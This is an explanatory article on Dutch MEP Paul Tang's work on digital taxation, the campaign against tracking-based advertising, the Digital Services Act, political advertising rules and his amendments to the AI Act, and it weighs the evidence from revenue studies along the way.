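# Paul Tang on surveillance advertising, the AI Act and Big Tech lobbying

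## Paul Tang's career and how EU digital law is made

Paul Tang is a Dutch economist and Labour politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024. He worked first on corporate tax and later on the business model of the large technology companies, particularly surveillance advertising (or tracking-based advertising). Companies that use it record a person's behaviour across sites and apps, build a profile from it, and choose ads based on that profile. Tang co-founded the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and outside supporters who want to end the practice. He helped negotiate the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online platforms, and signed amendments to the AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems. He also filed complaints about hidden lobbying by technology companies.

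### From the planning bureau to Almere

Tang comes from Haarlem and studied economics at the University of Amsterdam. From 1995 to 2005 he worked at the Central Planning Bureau, the Dutch government's economic forecasting institute. In 2000 he received a doctorate for a dissertation on endogenous growth theory, which explains growth by causes inside the economy, such as spending on research. He then worked at the Ministry of Economic Affairs. In March 2007 he entered the Dutch House of Representatives for the Labour Party (PvdA). He was 35th on the party's list and got a seat because several Labour MPs had left to join the cabinet. He was the party's finance spokesman during the 2008 financial crisis, campaigned against executive bonuses, and left the House in June 2010.

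He returned to politics in 2014 at the head of Labour's list for the European elections, and joined the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the centre-left group in the European Parliament. *Paul Tang*, a biography published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, lists his priorities as tax evasion, digital taxation, sustainable finance and platform regulation. In September 2020 Parliament opened a subcommittee on tax matters, whose members elected him chair by acclamation. In a statement that day, he put the revenue lost to tax dodging at about €1 trillion a year (European Parliament, *Paul Tang elected as chairperson of the new subcommittee on tax matters*).

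Tang did not stand for a third term. Sources differ on the day he left Parliament. EU Monitor's *Dr. P.J.G. (Paul) Tang*, which reproduces the entry on the Dutch site Parlement.com, gives 30 May 2024, the date he took office in the city of Almere. Parliament's own data give 15 July, the end of the term. He started in Almere as alderman and first deputy mayor. The Municipality of Almere's *Municipal executive* now lists another alderman as first deputy and Tang as responsible for housing and spatial development. His party there is PRO, which DutchNews' *MP Esmah Lalah quits parliament for Amsterdam council youth role* (2026) describes as the merged successor to the alliance of Labour and the green party GroenLinks.

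### A tax on advertising and data

Tang's work on technology companies began with their taxes. After the LuxLeaks revelations about Luxembourg's deals with multinationals, he sat on a series of parliamentary committees on tax avoidance. He then became rapporteur, the member who leads a committee's work on a text, for a proposal to calculate large companies' taxable profit the same way across the EU. Parliament adopted his report unchanged on 15 March 2018. Agence Europe's *European Parliament agrees on its vision* noted that states whose economies depend on tax competition had opposed the plan without compromise for years.

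Six days after that vote, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two further directives, aimed at digital firms. Corporate tax traditionally follows physical presence, so a company that sells advertising aimed at Dutch users but has its office in another country may owe little or no tax in the Netherlands. One directive would have changed that permanently by defining a "significant digital presence". The other proposed an interim digital services tax, and Tang became its rapporteur.

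According to the European Parliament's *Common system of a digital services tax* (2018), the stopgap would have taxed revenue from three activities: advertising targeted at the users of a site or app, platforms that bring users together, and the transmission of data collected about users. It would have applied to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than €50 million in taxable revenue in the EU. The rate was 3% of gross revenue, not profit. Two of the three activities were close to the trade that Tang would later try to ban, but at this stage he was only asking to tax its revenue.

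His draft report, presented in October 2018, went further than the Commission's proposal by raising the rate to 5% and extending the tax to video, audio, text and online sales of goods, according to Agence Europe's *Paul Tang defends ambitious vision of digital services tax at European Parliament*. Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's records, lists his amendments to the companion directive in *13 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2018/0072(CNS)*. One would have made data collection itself a sign of presence if a company collected more than 10% of its group's stored digital content in a year.

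The European Parliament's *Posėdžio stenograma* (2018) is the verbatim record of the plenary debate on 12 December 2018. Tang said that Amazon, Google, Facebook, Uber and Airbnb brought problems such as the spread of fake news and also failed to contribute to public services. He said Google paid 86% of its profit tax in the United States, so Europe could not expect Washington's help. He again asked for a 5% rate. This annoyed Gabriel Mato of the centre-right European People's Party, who said the Socialists had broken a deal made about a week earlier to keep the rate at 3%.

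Bernd Lucke, a German conservative, attacked the premise. He argued that a company with no offices in a country uses less of its infrastructure, so perhaps it ought to pay less tax there, and that the Commission had never said how it measured fairness. Parliament answered with average effective tax rates of 9.5% for digital businesses and 23.2% for traditional ones. If those figures are right, they show a gap but not whether it is unjust, which was Lucke's point.

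The next day Parliament adopted Tang's report by 451 votes to 69, with 64 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Common system of a digital services tax*, members added digital content and the processing of user data to the tax base and lowered the EU revenue threshold to €40 million. The rate stayed at 3%, but the Commission was to assess raising it to 5% after two years.

None of this was binding, because on tax the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, decides alone and unanimously after hearing Parliament's opinion. The Austrian minister who spoke for the Council in the debate had already told Parliament that the member states were not unanimous, and that France and Germany had suggested a narrower scope. Their version would have taxed only advertising revenue, and Tang called it incomprehensible. In March 2019 the finance ministers blocked the proposal and left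 the matter to talks at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies. Parltrack lists the file as "Awaiting final decision". In April 2019 Tang and the Labour MP Henk Nijboer presented a bill for a Dutch digital services tax.

### From proposal to law

Most EU digital law is made differently, through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and Council have equal power and no single government has a veto. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An MEP who switched from working on platform taxes to platform regulation could therefore help make the law rather than only advise on it.

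The procedure starts with a Commission proposal. Parliament can ask for one in an own-initiative report but can't normally table a bill itself. Parliament assigns the proposal to a lead committee (sometimes to two jointly), and other committees may send opinions. The rapporteur writes a draft report, which consists largely of amendments to the Commission's text, and other members table their own amendments. The rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other political groups, then merge as many competing amendments as they can into compromises. The committee votes, and its text goes to the plenary of all MEPs, who may vote on further changes or let the committee's version stand as Parliament's negotiating position.

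Meanwhile the Council settles its own position, and the two sides meet the Commission in trilogues, closed negotiations on the final text. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, with the shadow rapporteurs present, and the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the member states. Negotiators usually work from a table with the three institutions' versions side by side and a fourth column for the compromise. If they agree, the text becomes law once Parliament and the Council have both approved it. If not, there are further readings. A regulation such as the DSA applies directly in every member state, while a directive first needs national legislation.

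An MEP's influence depends a good deal on their role in this process. Under Parliament's own definition, printed on members' profiles such as the European Parliament's *Tom BERENDSEN*, rapporteurs are responsible for the draft, the compromise amendments and the talks with the shadow rapporteurs. This gives them control over wording, but they can achieve little without a majority. A shadow rapporteur can't set the first draft but can offer their group's votes in exchange for changes. The rapporteur for an opinion does a similar job in a second committee, whose amendments the lead committee can normally vote down. Any MEP may sign an amendment in committee, which puts the demand on record, but the people who negotiate the compromises mostly decide what happens to it. In plenary, an amendment needs the backing of a committee, a political group or one in twenty members.

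Tang held nearly all of these positions at one time or another:

| File | Parliament's power | Tang's role |
|---|---|---|
| Common corporate tax base | Opinion only | Rapporteur |
| Digital services tax | Opinion only | Rapporteur |
| Own-initiative work before the DSA (2020) | Request to the Commission | One of the rapporteurs |
| DSA and its sister law on the market power of large platforms, the Digital Markets Act | Equal to Council | Among the negotiators |
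| Regulation on political advertising | Equal to Council | Shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee, which was not the lead committee |
| Regulation on child sexual abuse material online | Equal to Council | Shadow rapporteur in the lead committee |
| AI Act | Equal to Council | Signatory of amendments |

Tang was rapporteur on the digital file where Parliament had the least power. Parltrack's *10 Shadow reports of Paul TANG* includes the child abuse regulation and several laws on money laundering and police data, but none of the main reports on the DSA, the Digital Markets Act, political advertising or the AI Act. Other people drafted the reports on those four laws, and Tang had to work through them to achieve anything.

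This affects how to read the evidence. A speech shows a politician's view, or at least the view he wants people to hear. An amendment is more exact because it commits its signatories to particular words, but someone in a long list of signatories may have written it or only agreed in passing. The final text shows the result but not who caused it. On the digital services tax, Tang demanded 5% in both his speech and his draft, and the adopted report had 3% with a review clause that mentioned 5%. It is a fair guess that the clause was what remained of his demand. But several groups had haggled over the rate, as Mato's complaint shows, and the text alone doesn't show which of them wrote the clause or why.

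### How an advertisement reaches a reader

Suppose someone opens an article about knee operations in a newspaper that sells tracking-based advertising. Advertising companies began collecting data about this reader long before, through code in the sites and apps the reader used. The code stored an identifier in the browser (a cookie) or read the advertising number that a phone's operating system assigns, and sent back a record of what the reader viewed, searched for or bought. Data companies combine the records that share an identifier and infer things such as an age bracket, a likely income, an interest in running or perhaps a pregnancy. This is profiling, the automated processing of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, and it doesn't require the person's name.

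When the article loads, the newspaper's software offers the advertising space to an exchange, an automated marketplace that sells it one view at a time. The exchange sends a request for bids to many potential buyers, typically with the page address, the type of device, a rough location and the identifier. Each buyer's software looks up the identifier, estimates what the reader is worth to an advertiser, and bids. The auction takes around a tenth of a second. The winner's advertisement appears on the page, and more code records whether the reader clicked on it or later bought the product, which adds to the profile. Losing bidders also receive the request, so one page view can pass data about a reader to many companies that never show that reader an advertisement.

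Large platforms can do most of this in-house. Facebook identifies its users by their logins, collects more data about them through its code on other companies' sites, and runs its own auction among advertisers.

Contextual advertising matches advertisements to the content of a page. A maker of knee braces buys space beside an article about knees, and someone who has never looked up a knee problem before sees the same advertisement as a patient who has been reading about them for months. Software may still auction the space, and the seller may take account of language, region or time of day. But contextual advertising doesn't use the reader's history, so the brace maker can't follow the patient to a weather site the next morning, and a shop can't remind someone there of the shoes they left in an online basket.

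### The rules before the Digital Services Act

The EU already regulated the use of personal data for advertising when Tang took up the issue. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, counts online identifiers as personal data where they can single a person out, so an advertising profile without a name generally falls under it. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process such data. For advertising, companies mostly relied on consent, a contract with the user, or "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the rights of the person concerned. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Companies must also tell people what data they collect and why. Anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop.

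The GDPR is stricter about special categories of personal data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may process these only if an exception applies, and the most important exception for advertising is explicit consent. If an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must give or authorise it for children under 16, though member states may lower this age to 13. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

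An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, covers cookies themselves. Since it was revised in 2009, it has required sites to get consent before storing or reading information on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. Cookie banners come from this rule. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

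Tracking-based advertising remained legal throughout. A company that obtained valid consent could profile an adult for advertising, and with explicit consent it could use health data or political opinions. Data protection authorities and courts had to decide, case by case, whether a person who clicked "accept" on a banner had really agreed to the advertising auction behind it.

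## The campaign to ban surveillance advertising: arguments, market data and votes

Tang thought deciding such cases one at a time would never change how the market worked. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the DSA together with the Digital Markets Act and promised to bring the large platforms under democratic control. In *Biting through*, an op-ed on the two proposals, Tang welcomed the transparency duties and higher fines but complained that the "revenue model of data hoarding and personalised advertising remains untouched". He wanted the EU to restrict such advertising, if not ban it.

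Tang's case was mostly economic. By his figures, Facebook earned 99% of its turnover from advertising and Google 86%, and together they took half of all online advertising. The personal data they hold helps them keep users' attention, which attracts advertisers but also helps fake news and hate speech spread. Publishers lose because they are no longer the only sellers of access to their readers. Once a tracker on a newspaper's site has recognised a reader, an advertiser can reach the same person somewhere cheaper. Tang said advertisers lose too, because studies show that non-personalised advertising is much more effective, but he named no study. His one example was Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster NPO.

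Tang said less about minors, though he listed them first when he attacked "a business model that harms our minors, privacy, advertisers and media publishers". The op-ed mentions that 70% of Dutch primary schools use Google's hardware or software and that a few companies get hold of teenagers early. This raises a concern about dependence but doesn't show how tracking-based advertising affects children.

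In *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads*, a statement for the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, Paul Tang called enforcement of the GDPR a necessity but said that the big companies try to get around every earlier rule. Patrick Breyer, a German MEP in the coalition, gave a fuller reason for going beyond enforcement in *A Guide to EU Legislators' Push to Ban Microtargeted Advertising* (Cross-Kovoor, 2021). He argued that people can't foresee what a profile will reveal about them and that political manipulation harms society as a whole, so one person's consent can't settle the matter. Alexandre de Streel, an academic who had studied online advertising for Parliament, supported more limited measures. He told The Markup that better enforcement of the GDPR and a ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into agreeing, would be going in the right direction.

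### The Tracking-free Ads Coalition

The coalition opened with an online debate on 28 January 2021. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and Linda Worp of Ster gave the keynotes, and Tang then joined a discussion with Google's Jens Redmer and Eliška Pírková of the digital rights group Access Now. The invitation from EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights organisations, described a group of MEPs working towards "stronger regulation", a weaker aim than a ban.

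*ICCL's Dr Johnny Ryan keynotes European Parliament launch of Tracking-free Ads Coalition* (Ryan, 2021) lists 13 founding MEPs, including Tang, but Tang later put the number at 19. The founders came from four groups: S&D, the liberal Renew Europe, the Greens/EFA and The Left. None came from the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, so the coalition could not count on a majority.

More than 25 organisations, companies and academics soon supported the Tracking-free Ads Coalition. By September it had 20 MEPs and 44 supporting organisations, all of which wanted EU law to ban tracking ads, according to the European consumer organisation BEUC (2021). Security Boulevard's *Avast joins Tracking-free Ads Coalition* (2021) lists the security firm Avast, the email provider Tutanota and the Wikimedia Foundation among the supporters. Some of these companies sell privacy products, so a ban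 would also have helped their business.

Later that year, Tang and other members also wrote to Europe's 100 largest advertisers, according to PvdA's *Time for big companies to take responsibility*. They noted that companies had spent €69.4 billion on digital advertising in Europe in 2020 and asked why the recipients still used tracking.

### What publishers earn without tracking

Ster stopped using advertising cookies on 1 January 2020 and has sold contextual advertising since. Its revenue was 61% higher than a year earlier in January and 76% higher in February, according to Brave's *New data shows publisher revenue impact of cutting 3rd party trackers*. Brave makes a browser that blocks trackers, so it has an interest in the result, but it used Ster's own accounts. Growth continued after the pandemic reached the Netherlands. Ster sold 174% more display advertisements and 26% more video advertisements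 in the first half of 2020, according to Brave's *Update (Six Months of Data)*. Brave gives no revenue total for those six months.

However, the year before was a low base. Ster explains that when it began asking visitors for explicit consent under the GDPR, only one in ten agreed, so it lost 90% of its online advertising space. A seller that goes from filling a tenth of its space to filling all of it doubles its revenue even if the price of each advertisement falls by 80%. Ster had also invested in describing its content, for example by analysing the subtitles of its videos, and paid fewer intermediaries. According to a sponsored Digiday article, *How major publishers are driving revenue with brand lift measurement*, display campaigns grew by 30% in the second half of 2020, and Ster credited half of that growth to surveys that showed advertisers whether people remembered the brand.

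Ster's experience shows that contextual advertising can earn more than tracking the few visitors who agree to be tracked, but not that it earns more than tracking everyone. The first comparison may be the relevant one for a European publisher that properly asks for consent.

*Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) reports a randomised experiment that Google ran from May to August 2019 on sites that sold advertising through its system. For a small random share of users, Google switched off personalised data, so they saw only non-personalised advertisements, such as contextual ones. Among the 500 largest publishers, average revenue from those users was 52% lower than from the control group, and the median publisher lost 64%. News sites lost 62% on average.

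A few months earlier, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, had reported that a cookie raised a publisher's revenue by only about 4%. They used millions of sales from one week in May 2016 on 60 websites of a single media company. Advertisers paid on average $1.18 per thousand advertisements when the user had a cookie and $0.74 when the user had none, a gap of 37%. But users without cookies differed in other ways, and Apple's Safari browser, for example, blocked many cookies by default. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each view was to come with a cookie, given the device, browser, location and so on, and gave more weight to views that resembled the opposite group. Most of the gap then disappeared. (Their adjusted averages, $0.93 and $1.02, are actually about 9% apart. The 4% comes from a version of the model that uses logarithms.)

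Google's researchers attribute the disagreement partly to the single publisher and partly to the method. Such an adjustment works only if it captures every relevant factor, and it can remove part of the cookie's effect if the cookie itself influences some of those factors. Randomisation avoids both problems, and Google's sample was far larger and more recent. Google's is the better study of what a publisher loses when only some of its users become untrackable, even though Google profits from tracking. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2020) found an effect between the two estimates, with prices about 30% lower when no tracking data was available.

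Neither study reproduces the conditions of a ban, though, because most users remained trackable and ad buyers who wanted a profile could bid for someone else. Under a general ban, those buyers would have to accept contextual advertising or spend the money elsewhere. Google acknowledges in its paper that it measured only immediate effects and that advertisers might cut their budgets.

Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*, studied a longer period, after Apple blocked third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers from September 2020. Revenue per advertisement fell only temporarily on iPhones and rose for a while on desktop computers, where tracking largely continued. But the recovery on iPhones probably came from new ways of tracking people. The more worrying precedent for Tang's proposal is children's content on YouTube. Research cited in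 the paper found that a restriction there left advertisers no trackable audience to move to, and the supply of videos fell considerably.

His claim about publishers depends largely on how much of the money intermediaries take. EFF, an American digital rights group, recounts that in 2016 staff at the *Guardian* bought advertisements in their own newspaper and found that as little as 30% of the money reached it. At that rate, a paper would earn more by selling the same space directly for half the price. Ster saved those costs by leaving the auction chain, which the publishers in Google's experiment still used.

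### The objections from small business

IAB Europe, the trade body for digital advertising, led the opposition. Its chief economist Daniel Knapp argued, in Cross-Kovoor's summary, that small firms can't survive long without sales and need to spend their small budgets on likely buyers. He also said that a ban would reduce the revenue that pays for free news. In *Personal ads crucial for SMEs and other small organizations*, Janssen made a similar plea on behalf of DDMA, the Dutch data-marketing association, and extended it to organisations that use personalised ads to raise funds. Implement Consulting Group later estimated in *Economic value of Personalized digital ads in the EU* that personalised advertising brings small and medium-sized firms €80 billion in extra revenue, and that publishers earn twice as much from it as from contextual advertising.

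The replies were of mixed quality. Augustine Fou, a consultant on advertising fraud, told Cross-Kovoor that tracking data is often wrong and that the small firms most committed to personalised advertising are also the most exposed to fraud. Tuta's *You are being tracked, profiled & targeted online* (2021) reprints a letter in which fourteen privacy-minded companies told regulators that they did well without personalised advertising. Their experience proves little about a shop selling wedding shoes. A better reply is that a ban would also apply to the shop's larger competitors, but they can afford to advertise to everyone and the shop can't. Cross-Kovoor doubted that newer publishers could repeat Ster's success, since advertisers seek out a national broadcaster anyway. Even Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal documents, declined to support a complete ban.

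### From a phase-out to a partial ban

Tang's demand appears in parliamentary records from before the coalition. In June 2020 the legal affairs committee was preparing Parliament's requests for the future DSA. Its draft favoured advertising that did not require "extensive" tracking, and Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2019(INL)* (2020) includes one that would replace "extensive" with "any". Another called for a "phase-out prohibition on personalised advertisements, starting with minors". That October a narrow majority of Parliament asked the Commission to consider phasing out targeted advertising. The request was close to Tang's wording but was not binding, and the Commission proposed only transparency requirements.

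Tang and his allies then tried to write the ban into the DSA. Parltrack's *99 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/0361(COD)* shows versions of it in four committees. One, in the civil liberties committee, would have forbidden online services to "collect or process personal data" to decide who sees an advertisement. Services could still have used keywords, the device's language or the region, provided nobody could identify a person by combining them. A version in the internal market committee, which led on the DSA, would also have required services to show the advertisement in real time and not to store the related data. None of these versions made an exception for consent.

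According to an accompanying recital, a paragraph that explains a law's purpose, large platforms combine enormous amounts of data, use it to strengthen their position and push smaller rivals into copying them. A ban would therefore help competition as well as privacy. The next recital gave a car advertisement on a website about cars as an example of what would stay legal. Other amendments, prepared in case targeting remained legal, required platforms to disclose who financed an advertisement and what it cost, and to keep it in a public archive for five years instead of one.

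Support for a full ban weakened as the text moved through the committees. The civil liberties committee's opinion of July 2021 kept a ban for children, sensitive data and political advertising but accepted other targeting for people who freely opted in. Christel Schaldemose, the DSA's rapporteur and a Danish Social Democrat, wanted targeting off by default, with users able to turn it on. In December the lead committee adopted a text that, according to Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising*, "falls far short" of addressing the harms.

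On 19 January 2022, MEPs rejected an outright ban on targeted advertising. *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information* (Meyer, 2022) described the proposed ban as a far-left amendment. MEPs overwhelmingly backed a ban on targeting with sensitive data and on targeting minors. A third proposal, requiring platforms to offer people who refused consent "other fair and reasonable options" for access, passed by only 329 votes to 303, with 60 abstentions. The official summary, *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament, 2022), gives tracking-free advertising as an example of such an option. The next day MEPs adopted the whole text by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions.

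In People vs Big Tech's *MEPs Stand Up to Big Tech with Significant DSA Vote*, Tang thanked civil society and said its result had beaten a lobbying campaign worth millions. The Markup credited the coalition with many of the stricter rules, though it had interviewed Breyer, a coalition member. The vote on access was narrow, so it is the one whose outcome a small organised group could most plausibly have changed.

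The governments in the Council had asked only for more transparency. The negotiators agreed in April 2022, and most of the measures that had passed by comfortable margins survived, but the access rule did not. The Digital Markets Act has a similar rule, but it applies only to the largest platforms when they combine data across services. Tang told Tuta that the subject was now on the political agenda, "even though we didn't achieve to end all tracking and targeting."

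Two provisions contain the bans, which have applied to platforms generally since February 2024:

- Article 26(3) forbids online platforms to show anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. Explicit consent, which can make such profiling lawful under the GDPR, makes no difference here.
- Article 28(2) forbids them to show advertisements based on profiling with a user's personal data when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. They need not collect extra data to find out.

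A platform may still profile an adult by shopping habits, location or hobbies if it has a legal ground under the GDPR. Both articles restrict showing advertisements, whereas Tang's amendments would have stopped companies from collecting the data for advertising. The bans also cover only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and exempt most small ones. A newspaper that publishes its own articles is not an online platform, so the advertising auction beside an article on knee operations can continue under the older rules.

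Tang also got part of his fallback. Platforms must name whoever paid for an advertisement, and Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, list a public repository of advertisements among the duties of very large platforms. These requirements do not include the price or the five years from his fallback.

### Political advertising

In November 2021 the Commission proposed separate rules for political advertising, which became Regulation 2024/900. Tang was the S&D's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee, where targeting was the main issue. MEPs there and elsewhere wanted to restrict the use of data that a platform had observed or inferred, not data a person had provided. Project DISCO's *How A De-facto European Ban on Targeted Ads Could Pollute Your News*, an industry article, called the changes a de facto ban that would confuse citizens and make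 advertisements less relevant.

Parliament adopted the final text on 27 February 2024. Advertisers may use personal data to target political messages online only if the company responsible collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising specifically. The text also forbids profiling with special categories of data, even with consent, and targeting people who are more than a year below voting age. For adults, these rules are stricter than the DSA because ordinary data also needs separate consent. They are still much less strict than the contextual-only rule in Tang's DSA amendments.

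Most of the regulation began to apply on 10 October 2025. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU, saying that the definition was too broad and that reliable data on local elections was lacking. Meta followed in July 2025, citing unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Both had withdrawn by the time the rules applied, although the law didn't require it and still allows parties to buy untargeted or contextual advertisements. Campaigns lost two of their largest channels for paid messages, even for the kind of advertising Tang had recommended.

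### Consent, auctions and the Commission's studies

Tang continued to raise the issue of advertising auctions after the DSA. In early 2022 he proposed that Parliament urge the Commission to study competition in advertising technology, as the British and Australian authorities had done (Parltrack, *24 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2021/2185(INI)*). In November 2023, after the ICCL reported that other countries were using auction data, he initiated a question to the Commission about the exposure of political decision-makers, according to Agence Europe's *Targeted advertising, MEPs question Commission on possible measures to protect data*.

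Meanwhile, a Belgian case tested how far existing law could reach. Many consent banners use IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework, which encodes a visitor's choices and passes the code to the companies in the ad auction. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the framework broke the GDPR. The Market Court in Brussels annulled that decision on 14 May 2025 because of a procedural fault, but reached much the same result itself. It held that the code is personal data and that IAB Europe shares responsibility for how the framework handles people's choices, though not for the advertising that follows, and it upheld a fine of €250,000. Six years after the 2019 complaints, enforcement had produced a modest fine and the auctions were still running, which supports Tang's doubts about relying on the GDPR alone.

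The Commission has moved slowly as well. Its 2023 study concluded that the digital advertising market was not competitive and that existing law could not solve every problem, according to the European Publishers Council's *New European Commission study on how digital advertising impacts privacy*. Clifford Chance's *The future of ads regulation in the EU* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the Commission had withdrawn its proposal for a new ePrivacy Regulation for lack of support and was again looking for gaps in the law. On 10 September 2025 AWO, a digital rights agency, held a workshop on the preliminary findings of a study for the Commission, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks*. The technology industry association CCIA Europe (2025) sent comments the next month, hoping to shape the final version.

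A ban still has advocates, including vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. In *Perspectives for the Regulation of Personalised Advertising* (2025), it asks the EU to prohibit tracking and profiling for advertising. The think tank Bruegel (2026) prefers regulated markets in which users receive a share of the money that platforms earn from their data. It considers the collapse of personalised advertising a poor outcome because valuable online content would disappear with it.

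## Amendments on algorithms and the AI Act

Platforms use behavioural data to target advertising and to choose the posts and videos people see. Companies and police forces can also use AI to judge people by their faces or voices. Tang addressed the platforms' algorithms in 2020, before the Commission proposed the DSA or the AI Act.

Parliament was then preparing its requests for the DSA, and Tang was rapporteur for the civil liberties committee's opinion of July 2020. Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2020/2018(INL)* lists 14 amendments he proposed to the draft. In one, he asked for "transparency and explainability of algorithms", so that companies would have to account for their software's decisions or face penalties. In another, he asked for independent auditors to examine the algorithms every year, as happens in finance. He also called ranking algorithms "a black box to users"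 and asked that platforms show content in chronological order by default.

A month after those amendments, Tang explained his concerns about profiling in proposed changes to a separate report on the future DSA. According to Parltrack's *12 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2022(INI)*, he wanted Parliament to note that companies can very accurately infer "very intimate personal information" from seemingly harmless data, especially once they merge data sets. The amendment gives no figures, and its claim of accuracy is in some tension with advertising fraud consultant Augustine Fou's remark that tracking data is often wrong. A wrong guess can also hurt someone, but a right to see and correct the data would help more against a wrong guess than against an accurate one about an illness.

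In another of these amendments, he made an early version of his op-ed's argument about attention and fake news. He argued that divisive content keeps people on a platform longer, which yields more data for profiling and more time for advertisements. Only the gain in data depends on tracking, though. A platform that sold only contextual advertising would still earn more the longer its users stayed, so a ban on surveillance advertising would weaken the incentive to promote divisive content without removing it. To address the remaining incentive, the EU would have to regulate the recommender system, the algorithm that selects and ranks what each user sees.

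### Recommender systems in the DSA

The Commission's DSA proposal already required very large platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and to offer at least one option without profiling. Tang's amendments, which Parltrack lists under the civil liberties and economic affairs committees, went further. Platforms would have had to disclose the criteria they use, how they weigh them, the system's goal and the role of the user's own behaviour. The option without profiling would have been the default. Very large platforms would also have had to let users replace the built-in recommender with one from another company, and to give that company the same technical access as their own system has.

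Article 27 of the final law requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommender systems and why. Platforms that offer several options must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system.

Some of what Tang asked for is in the law, but the option without profiling came from the Commission. His proposal to make that option the default was probably the most important change, because many people never open the settings, but it did not become law. A platform can comply with Article 38 and still show a profiled feed to everyone who hasn't chosen otherwise. The law also doesn't give users the right to a recommender from another company, nor does it require platforms to disclose what their systems are designed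 to maximise. A platform can tell users that it ranks posts by "relevance" and their past activity without revealing that it measures relevance by time spent on the site.

Tang's amendments in the internal market committee included an article on "algorithm accountability". It would have required very large platforms to assess their algorithms' effects on fundamental rights and society and send the findings to the Commission, which could have recommended measures to stop an infringement. The DSA achieves a similar result differently, by requiring yearly risk assessments that cover recommender systems and yearly independent audits. The Commission had proposed both requirements in 2020, so they are consistent with what Tang wanted but can't be attributed to his amendments.

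### Thirty-two amendments to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 5 of the proposal banned a few practices, and Annex III listed "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. Developers of systems for these uses would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Article 52 required companies to disclose certain other uses of AI, such as deepfake videos. The proposal set no requirements for most other AI systems.

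Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the AI Act. Tang had a small part in it. Parltrack lists 32 amendments by him (*32 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2021/0106(COD)*), about 1% of the some 3,000 that MEPs tabled (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*). It lists 353 by his group colleague Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, who also spoke in the plenary debate of June 2023 (*Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Parltrack lists no plenary speech by Tang on the file, and he was not among the speakers when the two lead committees debated the amendments on 30 June 2022 (European Parliament, 2022).

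His 32 amendments fall into five groups:

| Subject | Number | What they would have done | The 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 7 | Define special categories of data and widen terms such as "emotion recognition" | Includes most of the terms, often more narrowly |
| Remote biometric identification | 7 | Ban it and delete the exceptions | Bans live use by police, with exceptions |
| Other bans | 9 | Ban face scraping, lie detectors, emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive traits and automated court rulings, among others | Bans some of these, several only in part |
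| Transparency | 2 | Delete the exceptions to deepfake labelling, and a duty to disclose systems that other amendments would ban | Keeps the duty and narrower exceptions |
| High-risk list | 7 | Add online advertising, some systems for children and some virtual assistants | Adds none of these |

The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) shows that at least 22 of the 32 amendments were joint, including all seven definitions and almost all the bans. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, is listed first on 14 of the 22, Benifei on seven and the German René Repasi on one, while Tang is never listed first. In three cases Tang signed the same text twice, because Vitanov and Benifei each collected signatures for identical deletions.

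Tang's definition of special categories of personal data refers to the list in the GDPR and is identical to one that Benifei and Tudorache had already put in their draft report. The final law has a similar definition, but it would very likely have had one without him. The rapporteurs had also introduced "biometrics-based data", a term for data about a body or voice that doesn't identify anyone, such as a facial expression. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, campaigners welcomed the new definitions but asked for bans on emotion recognition and on sorting people in public places by their bodies. Tang and his colleagues proposed bans of both kinds.

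Tang's signatures show what interested him. Vitanov's and Benifei's groups also tabled many amendments that he did not sign, on subjects such as the law's scope and the rules for managing risk. The ones he signed are mostly about inferring things from people's bodies, which is close to his 2020 complaint about inferring intimate facts from harmless data. One would have banned biometric categorisation at a distance in public places, including by an advertising screen that guesses the sex and age of passers-by. The 2024 law doesn't ban such a screen, but its operator must tell people about it.

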